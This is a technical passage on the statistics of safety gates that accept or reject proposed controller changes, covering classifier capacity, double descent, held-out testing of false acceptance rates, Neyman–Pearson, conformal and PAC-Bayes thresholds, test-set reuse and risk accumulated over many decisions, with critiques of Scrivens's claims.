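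All the baselines rest on the assumption that about half of the labelled controllers were safe. This is likely, even though only about 19% of random changes left the point-mass controller safe. If 81% of the training labels had been "unsafe", a classifier that rejected every controller would have scored 81%, and logistic regression would have been unlikely to score only 56.6%. The training sets therefore probably contained more safe controllers than the 57 and 190 that a 19% share implies.

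Logistic regression on raw weights fitted 72% of the labels. It would have fitted far more if a flat boundary had divided the safe proposals from the unsafe ones. The safety boundary for this controller is therefore probably curved on the scale of the changes that Scrivens made, so a useful gate on raw weights would need more capacity than a linear classifier has, and more labels to train it.

### Networks that fit random labels

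The deep MLP had about 41 parameters for every training label. A network with far fewer can fit any set of labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) constructed a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters that can fit any labelling of n points with d inputs each. For 1,000 controllers with 240 weights each, that is 2,240 parameters.

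The construction first projects all the points onto a line where no two coincide. It then gives each point its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that point on the line. Each unit can therefore correct the output at its own point without changing the output at earlier ones. This network has a single layer of 1,000 hidden units, so the construction does not prove that the deep MLP can also fit every labelling. The deep MLP very probably can, though, because it has 18 times as many parameters.

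Zhang and colleagues also showed that ordinary training finds such fits. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, first with the true labels and then with random ones, using the same training settings. Every network below reached at least 99.8% training accuracy in both cases.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
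|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| MLP with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 10.5% |

Networks with the same training accuracy had test accuracies ranging from 10%, the level expected from guessing, to 86%. Fitting random labels took only a few times longer than fitting real ones, and the networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced only some of the labels with random ones, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily with the share replaced.

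These results were surprising at the time because the usual theory ties good generalisation to limited capacity. A common measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a type of classifier can label in every possible way. It is 3 for a line in the plane and 241 for a linear classifier on 240 weights. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of labelled examples, training error is close to test error for every classifier of that type, including the one that training selects. This guarantee does not cover a network that can fit any labelling of its training set.

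The number of parameters is only a rough guide to capacity. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of sine curves with one adjustable frequency, which have an infinite VC dimension. They also point out that a classifier may still generalise well without a theoretical guarantee, because the theory covers the worst possible distribution of data and a particular problem may be much easier.

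### When an exact fit still generalises

Classical statistics predicts that test error falls as capacity grows, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported a second fall, which they called double descent. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to interpolate, meaning that it fits every training label. Test error then declines as the model grows further, sometimes to a lower level than at any smaller size.

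Linear least squares shows how the peak arises. At the threshold, only one set of coefficients fits all the labels, and those coefficients may be very large. Beyond the threshold, many sets fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the smallest of these if it starts near zero. Small coefficients are less sensitive to errors in the labels, so the test error can fall again.

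The part of the labels that no linear rule can explain acts as noise. If the inputs are normally distributed, with 240 inputs and n labels, where n is more than 241, this noise adds 240/(n − 241) times its variance to the squared test error.

| Labels | Extra test error, in multiples of the noise variance |
|---|---|
| 250 | 27 |
| 300 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

With only 100 labels the multiple is 0.72, because least squares then chooses the smallest coefficients that fit. However, it also misses much of any real pattern. Such a gate, trained on 240 raw weights, could therefore get worse as the number of labels rises from 100 to 240, and improve after that. A penalty on large coefficients reduces the peak in error.

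Networks are harder to analyse, and *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) says the general cause is still not well understood. In its experiments on image networks with 20% random labels, single networks showed the usual peak, but averaging the predicted probabilities of eight networks removed the peak from one measure of test error. According to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), earlier work found that more label noise makes the peak higher. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers no longer expect a peak with early stopping, which ends training before the fit is exact.

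Even past the peak, fitting the training labels exactly is only sometimes harmless. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes that almost all results on harmless overfitting in networks require far more inputs than data points. The point-mass gates had only 240 weights for 1,000 labels. The Swimmer gates had about three weights per label and the HalfCheetah gates about four, which is closer to those conditions but may not be enough. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) shows that giving a linear classifier an adjustable threshold adds conditions for harmless overfitting, and that these are strictest when labels are noisy. Gates normally have an adjustable threshold, and their labels are noisy when the oracle runs few simulations.

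When safe and unsafe cases overlap in the features, even a gate that interpolates its training data cannot have an expected test error below the lowest possible error described earlier. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the same argument to show that no amount of data can close the gap between training and test error for a model that interpolates noisy labels.

A network with as much capacity as the deep MLP would probably have reached 100% training accuracy on shuffled labels too, so its 100% on the real labels cannot show that it had enough data to locate the boundary. Nor does the score support Scrivens's view that the failure does not come from the network's design or training. The score isn't evidence against the network either, since the image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues also reached 100% and some of them worked well.

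### Predicting test error from the trained network

Researchers have proposed many formulas that predict test error from only the training data and the trained weights. With a reliable one, the builder of a gate would not have to label extra controllers for testing.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) tested 24 of these measures in about 1.6 million comparisons. They trained pairs of image classifiers that differed in one setting, such as width, depth or the amount of training data, and checked whether each measure correctly predicted which one generalised better. Every measure had at least one setting in which it was wrong every time. Most did well when only the number of training examples changed, and all had trouble with width and depth. Changing the width often affected generalisation so little that only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons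 stood out from random variation.

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) report similar problems. They trained the same image network with slightly different settings and calculated its path norm, a measure of the size of its weights. Changing the optimiser reduced the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 on small training sets, although test error barely changed. Another measure, which they describe as one of the best of its kind, gave nearly the same values for three data sets of very different difficulty.

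One measure, which estimates how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training labels, did better in their tests and correctly ranked the three data sets by difficulty. It does not account for how the network was trained, so a builder cannot use it to find out which training method gives a better gate. None of these tests involved controllers or measured δ, so a builder still needs to test the gate on held-out controllers.

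### Safe behaviour on unfamiliar tasks

Models with similar training performance can also differ in how well safe behaviour carries over to new tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to imitate either a teacher that took safety into account or one that ignored it. They then measured how far each controller's actions differed from its teacher's, on both training tasks and new ones. These results are about learned controllers, not gates.

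| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden regions | 0.6 | 145 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language model using customer-management software | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
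| Language model using customer-management software | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The errors can be compared only within a setting. They measure failure to copy the teacher and may differ from the rate of unsafe behaviour.

Slutzky and colleagues attribute the gap to how sharply the right controller changes from one task to the next. A quadcopter that ignores obstacles can fly to two neighbouring targets in almost the same way, but if a forbidden region lies in between, the safe routes may differ completely. The Lipschitz constant measures this sharpness as the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. When the constant is larger, the relationship between task and controller is generally harder to learn from a limited number of tasks.

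For a linear system, they proved a lower bound on how much steeper the safe relationship is. In their simplest case, where the control input, its cost and an alignment factor are all set to 1, the ratio of the two Lipschitz constants is at least 1/(6a), where a measures how strongly the system's state carries over from one step to the next. With a = 0.02, the safe relationship is at least eight times as steep. With a = 0.25, the bound is 0.67, so the theorem allows the safe relationship to be less steep. In their simulations it was always steeper, including in cases that did not meet the theorem's conditions.

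If the pattern holds more widely, a controller that copies a safe teacher well on familiar tasks may behave less safely on new ones, even if it still performs them competently. The oracle that labels a gate's training data should therefore include tasks that were not used in training the controller.

### Checking whether the capacity is right

The most direct check on training accuracy is to shuffle the labels. The builder randomly reassigns the existing "safe" and "unsafe" labels among the controllers, retrains the classifier with the same settings, and records its training accuracy. This needs no new oracle calls and keeps the share of safe labels the same. Without any real pattern, the chance that the real labels give a higher training accuracy than all of 19 shuffles is one in 20. Scrivens reports no such test.

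A network that fits everything will reach 100% training accuracy on true or shuffled labels, so the comparison has to use held-out controllers, where TPR at a fixed δ is the useful measure. With shuffled labels, TPR should be about equal to δ, and the spread over several shuffles shows how large a difference could arise by chance.

The builder should also train classifiers of several sizes on the same labels and compare them on held-out controllers. If training and held-out accuracy are both low, the classifier may be too simple or the features may overlap. Training a larger classifier on the same features will show which is more likely. If only held-out accuracy is low, the classifier has too much capacity for the number of labels. The range of sizes should extend well beyond the first one that reaches 100% training accuracy, because test error may peak there. Because the best of many results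 is partly luck, the builder should train each size with several random seeds and evaluate the final choice on a fresh test set.

Scrivens used two sizes of network on raw weights, but they do not form such a comparison because the smaller one, with 7,745 parameters, also had only 200 labels. It is therefore unclear whether a smaller network would have done better with the 1,000 labels. Calculating how many labels a given capacity requires is a separate problem.

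Regularisation limits the fit without changing the classifier's size. Weight decay penalises large weights, and early stopping ends training when held-out performance stops improving. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, weight decay alone raised test accuracy by about 0.3 points for Inception and 1 point for the MLP. Training Inception on randomly cropped copies of the images raised its accuracy by 3.6 points. The choice of network made a much larger difference, with Inception scoring 33 points higher than the MLP despite having a similar number of parameters. Inception processes neighbouring pixels together and applies the same filters across the whole image, which suits pictures.

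For a gate, the counterpart of cropping is adding the renumbered copies described earlier. This is worth trying before spending much time on weight decay. All copies of a controller must be on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. Otherwise a classifier can score well on the held-out set by memorising controllers from the training set.

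## How many controllers to label for training and for testing

A builder needs some labelled controllers to train the classifier and others to test the finished gate, and the two numbers are largely unrelated. The number for training depends on the features, the classifier's capacity and the shape of the safety boundary, so the builder usually has to find it by experiment. The number for testing depends only on the false acceptance rate δ the builder wants to demonstrate and the confidence required. For example, a gate that rejects all 299 randomly chosen unsafe controllers in a test very probably has a δ below 1%, whether its classifier has 3 parameters or 41,000.

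### Training in the worst case

The number of training labels needed in the worst case grows with the classifier's VC dimension d, the measure of capacity described earlier. If some classifier of the chosen type makes no errors, reaching a test error of ε takes a number of labels proportional to d/ε. If none is perfect, getting within ε of the best one's test error takes a number proportional to d/ε². A linear gate on 240 raw weights has a d of 241, so an ε of 0.01 gives about 24,000 labels in the first case and 2.4 million in the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

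Choosing a classifier takes fewer labels when one candidate is perfect, because the builder can rule out any candidate that gives one wrong verdict. A candidate with a test error of 1% has only a 5% chance of classifying 299 randomly chosen controllers correctly. With 100 candidates, one of them perfect, about 760 labels are enough to rule out every candidate with an error above 1%, at 95% confidence. If every candidate makes mistakes, the builder has to compare error rates, such as 20% with 21%. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many labels.

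In the worst case, which is an unusual one, a linear gate can fit any labelling of 241 controllers. Suppose one of them makes up 96% of all proposals and the other 240 share the remaining 4% equally, with labels that follow no pattern. The gate then mislabels about half of the rare controllers missing from its training set, so the training set must include half of the rare controllers to bring the test error down to 1%. This takes about 4,200 labels, because each rare controller appears on average once in 6,000 proposals.

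All these figures are for total error, not δ. If 5% of proposals are unsafe and every error is a false acceptance, a test error of 1% means a δ of 20%.

### Why training often takes fewer labels

Controllers that behave alike usually have the same label, so real proposals seldom resemble 240 unrelated controllers. Good features let the classifier use this similarity. In the two-weight system, a gate given the action at x = 1 only has to locate two limits. With n randomly chosen labelled controllers, a threshold set halfway between the nearest examples on either side of a limit misjudges about 1/(2n) of proposals on average. The error for two limits is about 1/n, or about 1% with 100 labels.

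Well-behaved proposals help much less if the features stay the same. In 1991 Opper and Haussler calculated the error of the best possible learner when the inputs are normally distributed and a flat boundary passes through their centre. With d features and a large number of labels n, the error is about 0.44 × d/n. With 240 raw weights as features, an error of 1% would still require about 10,600 labels, even though the problem is not adversarial. A builder with 1,000 labels therefore has more to gain from better features than from a better training method.

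Large networks can also do far better than the worst case. The Inception network described earlier classified 86% of new images correctly after training on 50,000 images. If we use its number of parameters as a rough stand-in for d, d/ε would be about 12 million images.

A learning curve is the practical way to find out how many labels a particular gate needs. The builder trains the same classifier on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels and measures each version on the same held-out controllers. Everything except the number of labels has to stay fixed, which was not the case in Scrivens's runs with 300 and 1,000 labels. Suppose the error is 8% at 1,000 labels. If it halves each time the number of labels doubles, it should reach 1% at about 8,000 labels. If it falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, reaching 1% will take 64,000. A curve that levels off early suggests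 overlapping features or too little capacity, neither of which more labels will fix.

### A claimed barrier to learning

In the theory paper, Scrivens argues that a gate with a shrinking δ would eventually run out of data. According to Proposition 2, if the gate's δ at step n is at most c/nᵖ, with p above 1, its training set must grow at least in proportion to d × n²ᵖ. With p = 2, ten times as many steps would require 10,000 times as many labels, so a system that gains a fixed number of labels per step would eventually have too few.

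The proof starts from a standard VC bound. With m labels and probability at least 1 − η,

test error ≤ training error + √((d ln(2m/d) + ln(2/η)) / m)

Scrivens sets the square root equal to half the target error and solves for m, which gives a number of labels proportional to d/ε². Because the inequality is an upper limit on the error, that many labels are enough to guarantee the target. The true error may be far below the limit, so a gate may reach the target with far fewer labels.

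A gate that rejects everything disproves the proposition as stated, because its δ is zero at every step and it needs no labels. The proposition allows this gate because it has no condition on TPR. A linear classifier with an adjustable threshold can always be set to reject everything.

A repaired proof would need a true lower bound on training-set size. Such bounds exist, including one of order d/ε² for when no classifier of the given type is perfect, but they apply to the worst-case distribution of data. The proof would therefore have to show that safe and unsafe controllers resemble that distribution, and that the gate must accept a useful share of the safe ones. If a perfect classifier exists, the worst-case order is d/ε, and the exponent falls from 2p to p. Scrivens also describes the requirement as "exponentially growing training sets", but n²ᵖ is polynomial in n.

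The accompanying simulation does not support the proposition either. It used logistic regression with a VC dimension of 11, a separation Δs of 0.5 between the two classes, and five new labels per step. Scrivens reports that all 200 steps were short of labels and that the false acceptance rates added up to 41.17, an average δ of about 21%. Labels were short from the first step, so the run does not show a system outgrowing its data. The small separation is another explanation for the high δ, because with equally common classes this close together, the most accurate rule possible has a δ of 40% even with unlimited labels.

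### The zero-failure rule

Testing is simpler because the gate is already fixed. Suppose its true δ is at least 1%. The chance that it rejects one randomly chosen unsafe controller is then at most 99%, and the chance that it rejects n independent ones is at most 0.99ⁿ. At n = 299 this falls just below 5%. If the gate does reject all 299, the builder can claim a δ below 1% with 95% confidence. For any other limit δ₀,

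n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − δ₀)

which is close to 3/δ₀ when δ₀ is small.

| δ to demonstrate | Unsafe controllers, none accepted | One accepted | Two accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 6,290 |

The builder must choose a column before the test starts. A builder who plans to test 299 controllers, sees one accepted and then extends the test to 473 has had two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%.

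A gate's δ also has to be well below the claimed value for the gate to pass reliably. With 299 unsafe controllers, a gate with a δ of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time, and one with a δ of 0.1% passes 74%.

The rule also gives a sound version of the argument behind Proposition 2. To show that δ is below 1/n² at step 100, a builder would need to test nearly 30,000 unsafe controllers and have the gate reject them all. A system that gains five labels per step would have collected only 500 by then. This limits what the builder can demonstrate by testing, not what the gate can learn. The number of unsafe controllers needed grows as nᵖ instead of n²ᵖ and does not depend on d.

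### Why only unsafe controllers count

δ is a rate among unsafe controllers, so safe ones in the test set provide no information about it. They are useful for measuring TPR. A test on 1,000 random proposals sounds thorough, but if 5% are unsafe it contains about 50 unsafe controllers, too few to show even that δ is below 5%.

The number of oracle calls therefore depends heavily on the unsafe share q.

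| Unsafe controllers needed | Oracle calls if q = 81% | Oracle calls if q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | About 73 | 1,180 |
| 299 | About 370 | 5,980 |
| 2,995 | About 3,700 | 59,900 |

Each call in Scrivens's simulated robot experiment takes 410 milliseconds, so 3,700 calls take about 25 minutes. Demonstrating a δ below 0.1% would have been practical there, but none of the gates was that good. With the 30-second cart-pole trials described earlier, 5,980 calls would take about 50 hours, and about 299 of them would run an unsafe controller on the real machine.

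A builder can find unsafe controllers faster by searching for them, but the search may favour obvious failures that any gate would reject. The rule holds only if the test controllers are a random sample of the unsafe proposals that the gate will receive.

### Mutations of one parent

The calculation also assumes that the test controllers are independent. Controllers made by randomly changing one parent are independent draws from the proposals around that parent, so the calculation is valid for that parent. It fails if the builder applies the result to other parents.

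For a claim that covers many parents, the number of parents tested matters more than the number of changes to each. Suppose a gate accepts every unsafe controller near one parent in ten and rejects every unsafe controller near the rest, so its overall δ is 10%. A test on 299 changes to a single randomly chosen parent has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. A test on 29 unsafe controllers, each from a different parent, has only a 5% chance of missing the fault.

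Robotics researchers handle similar dependence by counting larger units. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses only one vehicle trajectory from each recorded driving scene, because trajectories within a scene are correlated. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) counts a whole run as one example, however many camera images it contains. For a gate, renumbered copies of a controller likewise count as one controller.

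### Neyman–Pearson thresholds

A gate can accept more than 5% of unsafe cases even if its threshold is the lowest at which it accepts at most 5% of a held-out unsafe set, because that set may happen to contain slightly easier cases than usual. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each, and the true error rate exceeded 5% in about half of them. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

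They fix this by setting the threshold higher by a small, exact amount. The description below takes "unsafe" as the class to control.

1. Split the unsafe labelled controllers at random into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on one half together with all the safe controllers.
3. Score the n controllers in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. For each rank k, calculate the chance of at least k successes in n independent trials that each succeed 95% of the time. Take the smallest k for which this chance is at most 5%.
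5. Use the kth score as the threshold, and accept only proposals that score above it.

The threshold is too low only if at least k of the n scores fall below the true 95% point, which is the score that 95% of all unsafe controllers fall below. Step 4 calculates the chance of this. With probability at least 95%, the finished gate therefore has a δ of at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any distribution of scores, provided that the controllers in each class are independent draws from one distribution.

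The smallest usable n is 59, and the threshold is then the highest of the 59 scores. This is the zero-failure rule again, used to set the threshold instead of to test it. If the builder accepts 90% confidence, 45 unsafe controllers are enough for a δ of 5%, while a δ of 10% at 95% confidence takes 29. (Tong and colleagues give the same formula but print these two numbers the wrong way round.)

A larger held-out set lets the gate accept more safe controllers with the same guarantee. In the simulated example, the two classes have normally distributed scores with means two standard deviations apart, and the best possible TPR at a δ of 5% is 64%. With 59 held-out unsafe cases, the rule typically gives a TPR of about 39%. With 500, it can accept 16 of them, and the TPR rises to about 57%.

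The number of inputs to the classifier doesn't affect any of this. Tong and colleagues applied the method to 498 tumour samples, 176 of them from high-risk patients, each described by 43,827 gene measurements. They aimed to miss at most 10% of the high-risk samples, with 90% confidence. Over 100 random splits, the miss rate on test data stayed within that limit with high probability, although the method wrongly flagged more of the other samples.

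Scrivens could have used the same procedure for the point-mass gates. If about half of the 1,000 labelled controllers were unsafe, setting aside 250 of the unsafe ones would have supported a δ of about 1.2%. A classifier close to chance would then also have had a TPR of about 1.2%.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with fewer unsafe examples but gives a weaker guarantee. Luo and colleagues use it for warning systems that should raise an alarm before a robot or car gets into danger. Applied to a gate, the method scores M held-out unsafe controllers and compares each new proposal's score with theirs. The strictest version accepts a proposal only if it scores higher than all M.

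If the next proposal is unsafe and comes from the same source as the M held-out unsafe controllers, its score is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the combined ranking. It is accepted only if it ranks highest, which has probability 1/(M + 1). This is 5% with 19 held-out unsafe controllers and 1% with 99. The argument requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out controllers and the new one is equally likely.

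The 5% is an average over all the held-out sets the builder might have drawn. The builder has only one set, and if its 19 controllers all happen to have low scores, the threshold will be too low for as long as the gate is in use. With 19 controllers, the chance that the gate's true δ is above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, and the chance that it is above 10% is 14%. With the 59 controllers that the zero-failure rule requires, the chance of exceeding 5% is below 5%. The extra 40 labels are worth collecting for a gate that will judge many proposals with the same threshold.

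Luo and colleagues describe a much larger saving. They say that a guarantee for one threshold takes a number of unsafe examples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed miss rate, compared with 1/ε for theirs. The 1/ε² figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows the same margin of error for a rate near zero as for a rate near one half. Measured rates near zero vary much less, and the zero-failure rule accounts for this.

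| Target δ | Conformal, on average | Zero-failure rule, 95% confidence | Hoeffding, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | About 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | About 1.5 million |

The real saving is about threefold. Luo and colleagues recommend using slightly more than the minimum number of unsafe examples, such as 30 for a 5% miss rate, to reduce false alarms.

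Their experiments show that the system's usefulness depends heavily on the score. On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, 50 to 70 unsafe examples kept the miss rate within one or two percentage points of the target, with false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations. In a robot grasping test with a target of 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of good ones. When random numbers replaced the score, the miss rate still met its target, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of good grasps, which would make it almost useless in practice.

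Luo and colleagues also repeated the driving experiment on a second data set with 100 random splits. They report variances in the miss rate between about 0.001 and 0.0024, which correspond to standard deviations of 3 to 5 percentage points, for targets between 2% and 10%. They concluded that the miss rate varied very little, but at the 2% target the standard deviation was larger than the target. Small test sets probably account for part of this variation, but the results don't show that a builder can treat the average miss rate as the rate of any one gate.

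The method uses only unsafe examples, so its guarantee still holds if the share of unsafe proposals changes. The same is true of a Neyman–Pearson threshold for a gate that is already trained. Neither guarantee holds if the kind of unsafe proposal changes, because that adds a mismatch term like the one in Zhou and colleagues' error bound.

A later extension, described in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), needs fewer labels because it uses the same unsafe examples both to classify and to set the warning threshold. Its warning system for a simulated quadcopter compares new situations with the nearest labelled ones. With 25 unsafe trajectories, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. A random forest needed separate examples for the two jobs, so with 10 of the 25 set aside for the threshold, its lowest guaranteed miss rate was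 1/11, or 9.1%. Adding safe trajectories to the nearest-neighbour method reduced false alarms across 20 repetitions. The guarantee still applies to the average over the data sets that might have been drawn.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory bounds the test error using the training data, so it needs no held-out test set. Farid and colleagues used it to train networks that predict from camera images whether a robot is about to fail. Their robot's controller stays fixed while its surroundings vary. A gate instead judges different controllers on a fixed set of test scenarios, but the same mathematics applies as long as each example is drawn independently.

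The method works with a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of one set of weights. The builder fixes a prior distribution before looking at the N training examples, then adjusts it during training. With probability at least 1 − η,

test error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/η)) / 2N)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution from the prior. A network with many parameters can have a good bound if training moved the distribution very little. To get a prior already close to the final distribution, Farid and colleagues trained it on separate data, with as many examples as they later used for the bound. Each prediction or trial uses a network drawn from the final distribution, and the bound applies to the average over such draws.

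| Task | Examples for prior and bound | Guaranteed error | Error in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 10,000 + 10,000 | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 10,000 + 10,000 | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Grasping, best controller | 5,000 + 5,000 | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Grasping, middle controller | 5,000 + 5,000 | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Grasping, worst controller | 5,000 + 5,000 | 14.2% | 11.8% |

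The guarantees are within about three percentage points of the measured errors, which is very close for a bound on a neural network. On a real drone, the predictors caught all 11 failures that occurred in 30 trials. By the zero-failure rule, this result supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 24%.

Total error is a poor target when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues give an example in which, once 87.5% of runs succeed, the most accurate predictor never predicts a failure, even with unlimited data. They therefore derive another bound that weights missed failures and false alarms separately. This bound depends mainly on the number of examples in the rarer class, which is consistent with the reason for counting only unsafe controllers in a test of δ.

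The PAC-Bayes bound is a poor tool for demonstrating a very low δ. With 10,000 examples, no training errors and no movement from the prior, it still gives an error limit of 2% at 95% confidence. Tighter versions of the bound would give about 0.08% in the same case. A separate test in which the gate rejected all 10,000 unsafe controllers would support a δ below 0.03%. The bound is more useful for guiding training, or when the builder can't spare labels for a test.

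Farid and colleagues prefer their PAC-Bayes guarantee to a conformal one because it holds with high probability for the data set that the builder has. In their toy example, many of the conformal predictors failed to meet the promised 5%, although the average did. But a builder who wants that kind of guarantee for a threshold can get it from the Neyman–Pearson rule with 59 held-out unsafe controllers, without using PAC-Bayes.

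### Using the same test set again

The zero-failure rule assumes that the test controllers had no influence on the gate. Suppose a builder makes 20 gates, each with a δ of exactly 1% but with unrelated mistakes, and tests them all on the same 299 unsafe controllers. Each gate has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the builder reports only a gate that passed, the claim that its δ is below 1% will be false.

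If the builder fixes the list of gates beforehand, the correction is modest. For 20 gates, dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by 20 raises the number of unsafe controllers required from 299 to 597. Even 1,000 gates require only 986, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of gates.

The same correction applies to thresholds. Suppose the builder trains ten classifiers, sets a Neyman–Pearson threshold for each on the same held-out set, and keeps the gate with the highest TPR. That gate is more likely to have a threshold that is too low, because a low threshold also raises TPR. Allowing each classifier only a 0.5% chance of a bad threshold restores the overall 95% confidence, but raises the minimum number of unsafe controllers needed for a δ of 5% from 59 to 104.

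Looking at individual test mistakes does much more damage than testing several gates on the same controllers. If a gate wrongly accepts three of the 299 test controllers, the builder can add them to the training set and retrain. The new gate may then reject all 299 only because it has memorised those three, while its δ on new controllers is unchanged. Correcting for the number of gates tested does not fix this, because the new gate depends on the contents of the test set.

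Someone other than the builder can limit the damage by keeping the test set and reporting only whether each gate passed. If testing stops at the first pass, the correction for a fixed number of attempts still works, because until then the builder has heard only "failed" and has no information about particular test controllers. Once anyone has used the test controllers to improve the gate, they belong in the training set, and the next claim about δ needs newly labelled unsafe controllers.

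## Adding up the risk over many decisions

A held-out test limits δ, which describes the gate's decision on one unsafe proposal, but a gate in use may evaluate hundreds of proposals. Even a gate with a low δ will probably let an unsafe controller through if the run is long enough. The risk depends on δ, the unsafe share q and the number of proposals N.

### Unsafe acceptances over a run

The chance that the next proposal is unsafe and gets through is q × δ. Over N proposals these chances add up:

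expected number of unsafe acceptances = q₁δ₁ + q₂δ₂ + … + q_Nδ_N

If both rates are constant across decisions, the sum is N × q × δ. This holds even if the decisions are dependent, because expected values always add.

The chance that no unsafe controller gets through is a product:

chance of none = (1 − q₁δ₁) × (1 − q₂δ₂) × … × (1 − q_Nδ_N)

This requires independent decisions, or rates that already take into account that nothing unsafe has got through so far.

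If a gate has a δ of 1% and half of all proposals are unsafe, the chance of an unsafe acceptance is 0.5% per proposal.

| Proposals | Expected unsafe acceptances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 600 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

The chance of at least one unsafe acceptance is never larger than the expected number of unsafe acceptances, and is almost the same when that number is small. This upper limit, called the union bound, holds even when the decisions aren't independent. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to programs that modify themselves. Each proposed change must pass a statistical test with its own allowed probability of error. If these probabilities add up to 5%, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%, even though earlier results influence later proposals.

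The union bound can be far above the true risk. In one set of simulations, Wu and colleagues allowed a 5% error on each test for up to 40 rounds, which gives a union bound of up to 2. Only 3.4% to 4.0% of the runs contained a wrong acceptance, partly because many of the proposals were real improvements or failed an earlier screening.

Uncertainty about δ also affects the two measures differently. Suppose a builder believes that δ is equally likely to be 0 or 1%. The expected number of unsafe acceptances in 200 proposals is still 1, but the chance of at least one is 43% instead of 63%, because there is no risk if δ is 0 and an average of two unsafe acceptances if it is 1%. The chance of at least one matters most if a single bad controller could wreck the machine, while the expected number is more useful if each unsafe acceptance leads to a repair.

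### Working backwards from a budget

A builder can also start from the total risk and work out the δ required. Suppose the risk budget B, the sum of the false acceptance rates, is 0.1 over 1,000 proposals. Splitting it evenly allows a δ of 0.0001 for each proposal. To support that δ under the zero-failure rule, the gate must reject all 29,956 unsafe controllers in a test. Rejecting all 299 in a smaller test supports a δ of 1%, which would cover only ten proposals on the same budget.

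Finding about 30,000 unsafe controllers takes about 60,000 oracle calls if half of the proposals are unsafe, while checking all 1,000 proposals directly takes 1,000. In general, let N be the number of proposals, q the share that are unsafe, and R the expected number of unsafe acceptances that the builder will tolerate. The required δ is R/(Nq), so the test needs about 3Nq/R unsafe controllers. Finding them among random proposals takes about 3N/R oracle calls, regardless of q. For any R below 3, the test therefore takes more oracle calls than checking every proposal directly. It can still be worthwhile if the calls are easier to make beforehand, for example in parallel on a cluster, than when each proposal arrives.

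### Two conditions for an endless run

The two conditions that all eighteen gates failed apply to an endless run. Scrivens calls them bounded risk (the δs add up to a finite total) and unbounded utility (the TPRs add up to infinity). Bounded risk requires a gate that makes mistakes to become stricter over time, for example by raising its threshold. Unbounded utility prevents it from becoming stricter so quickly that it effectively stops accepting safe controllers.

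Scrivens justifies bounded risk by saying that it leaves a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe controller, and cites the Borel–Cantelli lemma. The lemma instead shows that the number of unsafe acceptances is finite with probability one. The positive probability of no unsafe acceptances follows from the product above, provided that the decisions are independent and no unsafe acceptance is certain.

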